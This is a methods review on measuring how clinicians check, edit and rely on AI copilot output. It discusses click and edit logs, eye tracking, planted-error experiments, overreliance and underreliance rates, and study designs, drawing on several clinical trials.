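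Rahdari and colleagues also showed participants 14 designs for displaying a recommendation. Participants preferred tables, cards and scores that put everything in view, and disliked having to zoom or open layers. If a copilot prints the source beside each claim, clinicians can check it without clicking, so a better design could produce a lower checking rate when checks are counted by clicks. Researchers should therefore not use clicks to compare copilots with different layouts.

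The study did not test voice, but participants discussed it in interviews. People have to listen to a spoken answer in order, which makes it harder to skim or to switch between the answer and the chart. Listening also leaves few signs of checking beyond replays and follow-up questions. One participant's AI scribe had recorded the doctor's remark about a swollen hand as something the patient said. To catch that kind of mistake, a clinician needs a good memory of the conversation or a recording of it.

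### Edits to drafts

When a copilot writes a draft, software can compare it with the version the clinician signs. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot study of an AI scribe, reports that physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of notes unedited. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The vendor supplied this measure for only 960 of the 7,545 notes, so the figures may not represent the rest.

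The wide range may have causes other than how carefully physicians checked the notes. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% for family physicians. The scribe may have been worse at recording specialist examinations, or the specialists may have wanted a different format.

Counting changed words also gives too little weight to small but important edits. Deleting "no" from "no chest pain" changes one word in a 300-word note, while reordering the paragraphs may change dozens without affecting the patient's care. For AI-drafted discharge summaries, *Actionable Feedback* (2026) instead separates clinical edits, which change what the summary tells the reader about the patient, from edits to style and layout. Clinical edits include correcting a fact, adding something the draft left out, and specifying that a "recent headache" began five days ago.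 The type of edit also affects how long it takes, as in the message-editing study Cheng summarised.

Additions deserve particular attention because they can repair omissions. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, points out that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the clinician has to recognise what is absent. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, 73 clinicians made 855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions in 200 notes, or about nine edits per note. Some of the insertions probably repaired omissions, but others may have added the clinician's unspoken reasoning.

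The most direct way to interpret unedited drafts is to have independent reviewers check a sample for errors. If the reviewers find important errors in 5 of 100 unedited drafts, the clinicians were right to leave the other 95 unedited.

Studies that use edit rates to measure checking should also count only the patient messages that clinicians replied to, because an unused draft may just mean that the message needed no reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* reports from audit logs that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of drafts. But the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

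Reading time can also help show whether clinicians check these drafts. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, hospital clinicians used the draft as a template in 58% of cases. Those who kept more than a tenth of the text wrote their replies faster but took longer to read before acting, so they saved little time overall. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a similar result from 10,679 replies in primary care, where access to drafts increased reading time and left reply time unchanged. The extra reading time suggests that clinicians review the drafts, but any added text takes time to read, even if they don't check it.

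A high edit rate may be a sign of careful review, but it also suggests that the draft was not much help. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Burdick, who researches AI for patient messages, thinks that changing 75% of a draft may take more effort than starting afresh. Burdick guesses that physicians need to edit less than 30% for the benefit to be substantial.

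### Gaze and cursor movements

Eye trackers can record checking that involves no clicks or edits, which makes them especially useful in radiology. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a typical device, in which two infrared lights in front of the screen illuminate the reader's eyes and a camera records the reflections. These are used to calculate where on the screen the reader is looking. Software then identifies fixations, the brief pauses during which the eyes take in detail.

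*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom et al., 2025) had 12 radiologists read 150 screening mammograms with and without AI. Half of the women had breast cancer. With AI, the share of the breast covered by the radiologists' fixations fell from 11.1% to 9.5%, but the time they spent looking at the lesion rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. Their reading time hardly changed, at about 30 seconds. They were also better at telling cancers from healthy scans, with AUROC rising from 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

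Gommers and colleagues interpret this as a more efficient search, and the better accuracy supports that interpretation. But if radiologists look less at the areas the AI has not marked, they could be more likely to miss a cancer that the AI has also missed. An average over all cases cannot show whether this happens, because the AI was right in most of them.

In a later study, *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) looked at the AI's mistakes separately. Ten experienced readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it at least six weeks later. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed the cancer in 14 and gave a false alarm in another 14.

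| Type of AI mistake | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | Cancers the readers detected (median) | 71% | 39% |
| Missed cancer | Fixations per second | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| False alarm | Healthy cases the readers correctly cleared (median) | 21% | 39% |
| False alarm | Length of each fixation | 0.56 seconds | 0.54 seconds |

When the AI missed a cancer, readers' detection of these cancers fell by almost half, but their gaze changed very little, by less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Some readers may have looked at the cancer much as they had before but dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. Researchers who relied on gaze alone could therefore conclude that scrutiny was nearly normal and miss the drop in detection.

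When the AI raised a false alarm, readers looked more briefly and made better decisions. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as describing a "quicker, more superficial review" of these prompts. The AI's scores may have reassured readers. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI put three marks on a normal mammogram but gave them low suspicion scores of 35% on each of two views of the left breast and 10% on one view of the right. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something without AI, and only two did so with it. Because briefer looking went with worse decisions for the other kind of AI mistake, researchers need to report gaze alongside accuracy on the same cases. The readers always worked without AI first, so familiarity with the test could also have had some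 effect.

Longer gaze is not necessarily better either, since it may be a sign of unresolved doubt. According to *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning*, radiologists have to look directly at a small, faint abnormality to see it, but can still fail to recognise it when they do. The paper cites earlier research that found radiologists looked longer at areas where they missed an abnormality than at areas where they found one.

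Cursor movements are cheaper to record because this requires no special equipment. They are most informative when clinicians have to scroll, hover or turn pages to see the data. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), for example, screen recordings showed that senior clinicians examined the data more thoroughly than junior ones did.

### What questionnaires miss

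Asking clinicians whether they trust a copilot is easier than recording what they do with it. In a widely used trust scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, people rate 12 statements about a system, such as that it is reliable or deceptive, from 1 to 7. The average rating describes a general attitude, but checking varies from one output to the next. Two clinicians may also report equally high trust when one has checked hundreds of the copilot's claims and the other has never checked any because they trusted it from the start.

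Distrust does not guarantee checking either. One participant in the study by Rahdari and colleagues was sarcastic about the chatbot's sources and said it should not drive the reasoning, yet was among those who stopped reading while the answer was still on the screen. This clinician would probably have scored as sceptical on a trust questionnaire, and a manager might have taken that as a sign of careful use.

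Clinicians' accounts of their checking can be accurate when researchers ask at the time. In the same study, participants said they were skimming, and their behaviour on screen matched. Asking "How often do you verify the AI's output?" at the end of a month is likely to be less reliable, because clinicians may not remember and they know they are expected to say they always check.

Self-reports and logs differ more clearly on the time that AI saves, as in the Stanford pilot of discharge summaries. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that many clinicians felt less burdened, although measured time savings were inconsistent. A clinician's impression is therefore not good evidence that checking takes no time.

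Few studies seem to compare self-reported checking with logged checking of the same outputs, though such studies would be easy to run. After a case, researchers could list the AI's main claims and ask the clinician which ones they checked, and how. If a clinician reports checking eight of ten claims but the log shows three, they may be exaggerating, or they may have checked the other five from memory, which the log could not record. Asking how they checked helps to distinguish these explanations, but researchers should save the questions for later cases, because asking will probably prompt clinicians to check more.

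### Scoring whether clinicians check the right outputs

Checking every claim would cancel much of the benefit of a copilot. In an earlier randomised trial that Yeh and colleagues describe, Scout reduced task time by 37.6%, or about 3 minutes 45 seconds on a task that takes ten minutes without AI. If opening and reading a source takes 15 seconds, 15 extra checks would use up that saving. Most of those checks would probably find nothing, since a manual review of 187 of Scout's claims found no fabricated content. With a sample of that size, the true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 1.6%, and the review does not rule out other kinds of error.

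Clinicians therefore do best to concentrate on outputs that are likely to be wrong or would cause serious harm if they were. Researchers can measure the first of these with a simple score:

Checking gap = checking rate on wrong outputs − checking rate on right outputs

In this invented example, three clinicians each see 40 outputs, of which 10 are wrong.

| Measure | Clinician A | Clinician B | Clinician C |
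|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs checked | 9 of 10 (90%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Right outputs checked | 27 of 30 (90%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| All outputs checked | 36 of 40 (90%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Checking gap | 0 points | 60 points | 0 points |

A has the highest overall checking rate, but B checked nearly as many of the wrong outputs with fewer than half as many checks. Reporting only the gap would hide the large difference between A, who checks almost everything, and C, who checks little and no more often when the AI is wrong. Studies should therefore report both rates as well as the gap. Whether A's extra effort is worthwhile depends on the harm that the ninth wrong output could have caused.

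Ten wrong outputs are too few to estimate precisely how often a clinician checks them. If a clinician checks 8 of the 10, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 95%. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) had more wrong outputs. Of its 180 chest X-rays, 120 showed a nodule or mass, and the researchers set the AI's boxes to 80% sensitivity and specificity. That gives about 24 missed abnormalities and 12 false alarms, although only three radiologists took part.

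The right and wrong outputs being compared should also come from cases of similar difficulty, because an AI tends to be wrong on harder cases, which clinicians might examine more closely anyway. The outputs should look alike too. For example, researchers can compare mammograms where the AI correctly marked nothing with those where it marked nothing and missed a cancer. Taib and colleagues had 14 scans with missed cancers but only six that the AI had correctly left unmarked, too few for a firm comparison.

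A positive gap does not always mean that clinicians found errors by checking. A clinician may notice an implausible dose and open the source only to confirm the suspicion. Plausible errors do not raise suspicion in this way, so researchers should calculate the gap separately for obvious and subtle errors. Clinicians who check only when the AI disagrees with them will also miss the errors they share with it.

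Wrong outputs may be much rarer in routine use than in a study. If clinician B kept the same checking rates with a copilot that was wrong once in 200 outputs, only about one check in 50 would involve a wrong output. This could encourage the automation complacency described earlier.

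## Planting errors to test whether clinicians catch them

If a copilot is wrong once in 200 outputs, researchers would have to watch clinicians handle about 2,000 outputs to see ten errors. Deliberately planting errors in the output and counting how many the clinicians catch is much quicker. AHRQ notes that keeping a human in the loop only works if people review AI output effectively and consistently, and planted errors test directly whether they do.

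In a trial in Pakistan, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases and offered them diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. They published the trial in *NEJM AI* in 2026, and its preprint is titled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

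### Choosing, placing and hiding the errors

The best source of realistic errors is the copilot's own past mistakes. If a scribe has attributed a doctor's remark to the patient, as one participant in the study by Rahdari and colleagues described, a similar mix-up is a better test than an absurd drug dose that no current model would produce. The altered text should also match the original in length, tone and layout, because a clumsy edit can reveal the error.

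Participants need the information that would expose the error. If a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy and the simulated record doesn't mention it either, nobody can catch the omission. Clinicians from outside the study can review each altered output beforehand, confirm that the error is detectable, and rate how obvious and how harmful it is.

Each case should come with a correct output for some participants and a wrong one for others, as in the Pakistani trial, so that the cases are equally difficult in both conditions.

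Researchers can tell participants that the AI may make mistakes, which is true of every copilot, without telling them how many errors there are or where. Withholding these details is difficult because trials usually have to be registered publicly. In the Pakistani trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the number of flawed cases was in a field marked as hidden. But the public description stated that some recommendations would contain "deliberately flawed diagnostic information", and the title hinted at the purpose. A physician who looked up the study could have learned what to watch for.

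Participants may also warn each other. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) accepted no more than one physician from each clinic to limit this kind of contact.

Because this method withholds information from participants, researchers owe them a full explanation afterwards. They should first collect all ratings of confidence and workload, then ask participants whether they noticed anything wrong and whether they guessed the study's purpose. After that, they can show each altered output beside the correct version, so that nobody returns to work believing a false dose or guideline. Researchers should plant errors only in simulated cases, because an error missed in real care could harm a patient.

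### How many errors to plant

Planting errors in half of the cases gives researchers plenty of data, but makes the copilot far less reliable than any hospital would accept. Participants who spot one or two errors may start to doubt everything. They will then catch more errors than they would in practice, but also reject more good advice. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) argues that users would stay alert with a scribe that was wrong half the time, but tend to relax with one that is right 95% of the time.

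That is an opinion, and the Pakistani trial suggests frequent errors do not guarantee vigilance. Physicians in one group received wrong advice in half of their cases and still did considerably worse. They had only six cases and may not have noticed enough errors to become suspicious. An unrealistic error rate probably changes behaviour most when the errors are obvious or when participants learn the right answers as they go.

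A better approach is to give each clinician few errors and recruit more clinicians. If 60 clinicians each see 20 outputs, one of which contains a planted error, the error rate is 5% and the study records 60 encounters with an error. If they catch half of the errors, the true catch rate is probably between about 38% and 62%. Where each clinician sees several errors, researchers can report results for the first one separately, since nothing in the study has yet made the clinician suspicious. Comparing the catch rates for first and later errors shows whether vigilance rose during the session, provided the position of the errors varies randomly between participants.

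### What happened when physicians received flawed advice

The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes for the six cases, could use conventional references, and were free to ignore ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it. Three physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

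| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The intervals come from the preprint. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on the flawed cases, and by more among physicians who read the advice. The effect on the flawed cases would be smaller if some physicians noticed an error and then distrusted good advice on the unaltered cases. Reporting the flawed and unaltered cases separately would show which happened.

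Physicians in the trial could still be misled by bad advice despite their AI training. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so it compares only good advice with partly bad advice. A physician who scores 73.3% with a flawed copilot may be doing worse than they would alone, or about the same, and a hospital deciding whether to introduce a copilot would want to know which.

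Physicians also miss errors in text they are about to send to patients. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, and only one addressed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

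Physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to Epocrates. Since they missed about two thirds of the errors, they must have edited about a quarter of the drafts without fixing the error. An edit log would count those drafts as reviewed. However, physicians who write their own replies also forget things, so some of the omissions might have occurred without AI.

### Why the rate needs a baseline

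Clinicians can give the same wrong answer as the AI without having copied it. If a patient's symptoms misleadingly suggest a common disease, both may well choose that disease. A study that counts every match as overreliance will therefore overestimate it, most of all for mistakes that clinicians are likely to make without the AI.

Cusacovich and colleagues planted no errors in their Spanish simulation because the copilot made enough of its own. Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. The copilot listened to each conversation and kept updating a list of possible diagnoses. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, the physician could see the list. In the other 120, the copilot ran in the background, so the researchers know what it would have suggested.

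Physicians who saw a wrong suggestion gave a matching first diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, physicians still matched it in 19 of 47 consultations (40.4%), so only the difference between the two rates can be attributed to seeing the AI. After adjustment for physician and case, that difference was 17.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8). The interval includes zero, so the study does not establish that physicians over-relied on the copilot, but it does not rule out a very large effect either.

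The study's counts allow the same comparison for right suggestions.

| AI suggestion | Physician matched it when shown | Physician matched it when hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) | 16 points |
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) | 18 points |

Both differences are unadjusted and imprecise. Still, seeing a suggestion seems to have drawn physicians towards it about equally whether it was right or wrong. If they had been good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, the difference would have been much larger for the right ones.

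Matching a wrong suggestion is only harmful if the physician would otherwise have been right, and how often that happened can be roughly estimated from the counts. Physicians' first diagnosis was right in 79 consultations with the copilot and 61 without it. If every match with a right suggestion was a correct diagnosis, the first diagnosis was right in 6 of the 51 consultations where physicians saw a wrong suggestion (12%), compared with 14 of the 47 where it was hidden (30%). On that assumption, accuracy was 18 percentage points lower with the copilot when the AI was wrong, and higher by about the same amount when it was right.

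Equal gains from right outputs and losses from wrong ones would cancel out if the copilot were wrong half the time. With errors in 10% of cases, the same behaviour would produce an average gain of about 14 points. The average benefit in a planted-error study depends heavily on how many errors the researchers planted, so it means little by itself. It is better to report results separately for right and wrong outputs and weight them by the error rate expected in practice, though automation complacency makes even this an approximation.

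Overall, the share of consultations in which one of up to three diagnoses was correct rose from 62.3% to 74.6% with the copilot after adjustment, a gain of 12.3 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). For the first diagnosis alone, the gain was 9.2 points and not statistically significant. Consultations took 10.7% longer, or about 35 seconds. Physicians in both conditions had to work without reference sites, guidelines or colleagues, which probably made the copilot look more useful than it would in a clinic.

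The benefit came mainly from the harder cases. On the easiest quarter, physicians did 7.7 points worse with the copilot. This may be partly an artefact, because the researchers defined difficulty by how well unassisted physicians had done on each case. If those physicians got lucky on a case, it would count as easy, and the copilot would then seem to make results worse. One of the three researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the copilot and supplied the licence. The team did publish its data and analysis code, so others can check the results.

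### Separate rates for overreliance and underreliance

The basic definitions are simple:

Overreliance rate = wrong outputs the clinician followed ÷ all wrong outputs the clinician saw

Underreliance rate = right outputs the clinician rejected ÷ all right outputs the clinician saw

In the Spanish simulation, the overreliance rate was 57% before adjusting for the baseline. Physicians' first diagnosis differed from a correct suggestion in 16 of 89 consultations, an underreliance rate of 18%. Without seeing the suggestion, they would have differed from it about 36% of the time.

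The overreliance rate depends on the choice of denominator. If researchers divide by all cases, the Spanish rate falls from 57% to 21% (29 of 140), and it would fall further with a more accurate copilot even if physicians were just as easily misled. This overall rate helps estimate how often patients will be affected, but it does not measure how well clinicians detect errors.

When clinicians answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, researchers can define overreliance and underreliance more strictly. Overreliance is then the share of right first answers that become wrong after a wrong suggestion, and underreliance is the share of wrong first answers that stay wrong after a right suggestion. Underreliance was 52% (93 of 178) in the nephrology trial by Bentegeac and colleagues. A study that used only planted errors could not have measured this, so researchers need to examine how clinicians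 respond to right suggestions as closely as how they respond to wrong ones.

These versions are efficient because each clinician's first answer serves as their baseline. But committing to an answer may make people more reluctant to change it. If the copilot will normally show its suggestion straight away, a hidden-suggestion group like the Spanish one is a more realistic comparison.

Neither version measures partial use well. A physician may reject the AI's diagnosis but order a test because of something in its reasoning, and the score would record only the rejection. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) that evaluations built around trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to capture when a copilot is useful to clinicians. Asking participants for their next step as well as a diagnosis would capture some of what these rates miss.

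### Whether explanations help clinicians spot errors

Developers often add explanations so that users can judge whether an output is right. The largest recent test of this appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes experiments in which 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of skin conditions. Each participant saw 12 images and one of four kinds of AI output. The basic version gave a prediction and the model's confidence. The others added a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a large language model.

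Members of the public had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. Written explanations made them follow the AI more closely, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

| AI output | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prediction | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
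| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanations rarely described features that weren't there. More often they described an ambiguous feature as if it supported the prediction, for example by treating the irregular shape of an unusual mole as a sign of melanoma. A reader without medical training has little chance of noticing this kind of error.

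Physicians had the harder task of naming the disease from a photograph with no patient history. Their accuracy rose by 21.5 points with AI and barely changed when the AI was wrong. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians "were not tripped up" by incorrect assistance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, however, describes an effect that fades sharply with clinical training, "though not completely".

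The guarded version is safer because the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy could hardly fall. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been misled, but the accuracy score would not have changed. To detect this, researchers would have to count how often physicians switched to the diagnosis the AI suggested, as the Spanish study did.

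Low accuracy also distorts the study's measure of deference. Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. Physicians saw two or three wrong predictions on average. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each image would get all of them wrong roughly three quarters of the time, and so would usually count as deferential. This may help explain why deferential physicians had lower accuracy before they saw the AI. Xu and colleagues suggest that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but this measure can't separate deference from finding the images difficult.

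Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable. The share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher in the group that saw the AI's written explanation before giving their own answer than in the group that saw it afterwards. But the accuracy of final answers did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Physicians' accuracy was not clearly better or worse with written explanations than with the other formats. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports gains of 17.7 points with a written explanation and 25.8 with the basic prediction, but the difference was not statistically significant. Physicians' confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had written explanations (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08). Xu and colleagues think physicians' caution towards language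 models made them reason more carefully. Based on these results, a developer could reasonably include explanations for clinicians, but not as a safeguard against wrong output.

### Whether showing the AI's confidence helps

Displaying the AI's confidence could direct clinicians' attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. A 2026 follow-up to the Pakistani trial tested an accuracy cue and colour-coded confidence signals with 72 physicians. Trials like this need to report reliance on both correct and incorrect outputs, because a warning that makes physicians sceptical of everything will reduce overreliance but may still lower their accuracy.

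*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) studied the effect of displaying AI confidence to 28 US professionals, most of them radiologists. Participants classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, first without AI and then in four stages that added information about the AI's predictions. The model was correct about 81% of the time. A prediction counted as high-confidence if the model gave it a probability of at least 90%.

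Participants trusted and agreed with the AI less, and took longer, when it showed low confidence than when it showed no confidence figure. A useful warning should have these effects, but the model was probably less confident about images that were also hard for people, and those would take longer anyway. The stages also came in a fixed order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

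The results do not support the abstract's stronger claim that high confidence scores substantially increased trust and led to overreliance. Trust rose by about 0.1 points on the rating scale, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.169). The evidence for overreliance is a 1.5-percentage-point fall in performance with high-confidence predictions, which the paper reports as significant (p = 0.020). Performance fell much more with low-confidence predictions, by 8.7 points, yet the paper reports that fall as far from significant (p = 0.675).

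That combination is very unlikely within one experiment. If the two p-values were swapped by mistake, both estimates would have almost the same margin of error, as expected. The significant fall would then be for the low-confidence predictions, perhaps because the AI was wrong more often on those images. Either way, the study is poor evidence that displaying high confidence causes overreliance.

A planted-error study could test whether the confidence an AI displays affects how often clinicians follow it. Researchers would show the same wrong output with 95% confidence to some clinicians and 60% to others, and do the same with right outputs. Any difference in how often clinicians followed the output would then be due to the displayed confidence. The most useful version would also keep the confidence figures as reliable as the real copilot's, since clinicians may learn to ignore figures that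 are unrelated to whether the AI is right.

### When the AI is more accurate than the clinician

A serious objection to encouraging clinicians to catch errors is that more overrides may make care worse if the AI is right more often than the clinicians. Medical Economics, reporting on an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. It adds that people often override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

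The arithmetic in the invented example below supports the objection. An AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and three clinicians review all of its output. For simplicity, a clinician who rejects a correct output always reaches a wrong answer, and one who catches an error always corrects it.

| Reviewer | Underreliance rate | Overreliance rate | Right outputs rejected | Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
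|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 2% | 70% | 18 | 30 | 91.2% |
| Sceptical | 15% | 30% | 135 | 70 | 83.5% |
| Selective | 2% | 30% | 18 | 70 | 95.2% |

The sceptical reviewer catches more than twice as many errors as the trusting one but is still less accurate than the AI alone. A study that reported only how many planted errors each reviewer caught would rank the sceptical and selective reviewers equally, although their final accuracy differs by almost 12 points.

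Review improves on the AI only if clinicians correct more errors than they introduce. When the AI is right 90% of the time, the underreliance rate has to be less than a ninth of the share of errors they correct, and at 99% it has to be less than a ninety-ninth. If clinicians correct half of a 99%-accurate copilot's errors, for example, they have to reject fewer than about one in 200 of its right outputs. As copilots improve, general advice to be more sceptical will increasingly do more harm than good, at least as measured by accuracy.

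Some mistakes in medicine do more harm than others, but accuracy counts them all equally. Compared with the trusting reviewer, the sceptical one corrects 40 more errors but rejects 117 more right outputs. If an uncorrected AI error does at least three times as much harm on average as a wrongly rejected output, the sceptical reviewer is safer. This may well be true for a copilot that occasionally misses a drug allergy, where rejecting a right output may mean a phone call to the pharmacy. It is less likely where rejecting a right output means missing a cancer. Researchers can rate the harm of each planted error, and of rejecting each right output, before the study begins.

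Even if the AI does better on average, clinicians may also do better for some groups of patients or kinds of case. Planted errors can help show whether clinicians recognise those cases, provided the errors resemble the ones the copilot makes there. If clinicians' reviews still cause more harm than they prevent, asking them to review every output is hard to defend. A hospital could then ask clinicians to review only the kinds of output they improve, or have a second person look at any case where the clinician wants to overrule the AI.

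## Designing the study and analysing the results

Researchers have to decide what to compare the copilot with, which cases to use and how to analyse the answers. The trial of Scout, Duke's record-search tool, illustrates most of these decisions. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026) asked 20 clinical staff in seven specialties to fill in structured summaries from patients' records, covering, for example, what had changed since a kidney patient's last visit. Each person completed ten cases, five with Scout and five without. The 200 completed cases covered only 70 patients, because colleagues in the same specialty worked on the same ten charts.

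### The comparison condition

Without Scout, participants used only the record system, as they normally would. A hospital deciding whether to introduce a tool needs this comparison, rather than one that takes away clinicians' usual references. But the comparison cannot show which part of the tool helps, because Scout both searches the record and writes the answer. Better search alone might account for some of the benefit.

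To isolate the AI's effect, researchers can give both groups the same interface and switch the AI off for one of them. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, did this with 17 physicians in a Kyoto eye department, who wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients. Everyone used the same web system and equivalent templates, but only one group received AI drafts to edit. If the other group had started from a blank page, the researchers could have mistaken time saved by the templates for time saved by the AI. They also graded the unedited AI drafts, which had the lowest quality. The edited drafts were better than documents written without AI in most respects, so the physicians' editing improved the AI's work.

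A study can also compare an AI draft with a colleague's draft. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, ten residents spent ten minutes reading a patient's record and then had three minutes to improve each draft, without knowing whether a physician or an AI had written it. Hiding the source removes the bias from participants knowing when they have AI. This comparison shows which draft is the better starting point, but not how much time a clinician saves by having a draft.

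Researchers can also compare two products with each other. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) reports a crossover trial at Duke in which clinicians were more satisfied with one scribe and saved more time with it. Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues also conclude that both scribes reduced burnout, but establishing that requires a comparison with clinicians who have no scribe.

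The least reliable comparison is with clinicians who chose not to use the AI. In *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, the control group included clinicians who had tried the tool briefly and stopped. Anyone who found it slow or inaccurate could end up there, which left the more satisfied users in the AI group.

### Crossover or parallel groups

In a parallel-group study, each participant works either with or without the copilot, while in a crossover study each works under both conditions. A crossover needs fewer people because each participant acts as their own control, as Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019) explain in *CONSORT 2010 statement*, a reporting guideline for crossover trials.

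The saving can be large. Suppose that participants' usual workload ratings differ with a standard deviation of 12 points, and that each person's ratings vary from case to case with a standard deviation of 18. These are the most pessimistic values that Gao and colleagues considered when planning their trial. With 20 people and ten cases each, the standard error of the difference in workload, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, would be:

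- Crossover, five cases each way: √(18² × (1/5 + 1/5) ÷ 20) = 2.5 points
- Parallel groups of ten people: √((12² + 18²/10) × 2/10) = 5.9 points

A parallel-group study would need about 110 people to be as precise as the crossover with 20.

The main risk of a crossover is carry-over, where the effect of one condition persists into the next. In a drug trial, researchers can wait for the first drug to leave the body, but clinicians do not unlearn what they picked up from using a copilot. Participants who started with Scout might have learned from its answers where to look in a chart. They would then have done better when they later worked without it, and Scout's benefit would have looked smaller.

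A copilot's mistakes can carry over too. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked members of the public to classify images of fictitious tissue samples by colour. The AI was consistently wrong about one type of sample. Participants not warned about AI errors misclassified 35% of these samples with the AI on and 24% after the researchers switched it off. People who never had the AI misclassified 4% and 6% in the same two phases. If the AI users had served as their own controls, the AI would have appeared to add 11 percentage points of error instead of about 31. The task was artificial and the participants were not clinicians, but the result is a good reason to avoid a crossover when a copilot repeats the same mistake.

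Gao and colleagues tested for carry-over by checking whether Scout's effect differed between the first and second blocks, and found no significant difference. This is only weak reassurance, because the test compares people who started with Scout with people who started without it, which is less precise than comparing people with themselves. Dwan and colleagues advise against such tests and recommend that researchers justify in advance why they expect carry-over to be negligible. They also warn that dropping the second half of the data after a significant test biases the results.

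Practice and tiredness are easier to deal with. If half the participants start with the copilot and half without it, a general improvement during the session affects both conditions equally. Having everyone work without AI first, as in the mammography and brain tumour studies, avoids carry-over from the AI but leaves the problem of practice unsolved.

Parallel groups are usually better when clinicians will use a copilot for months or are likely to learn from it. Researchers can recover some precision by balancing the groups on measures taken beforehand. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* balanced its three groups on time spent in notes, burnout and clinic days per week.

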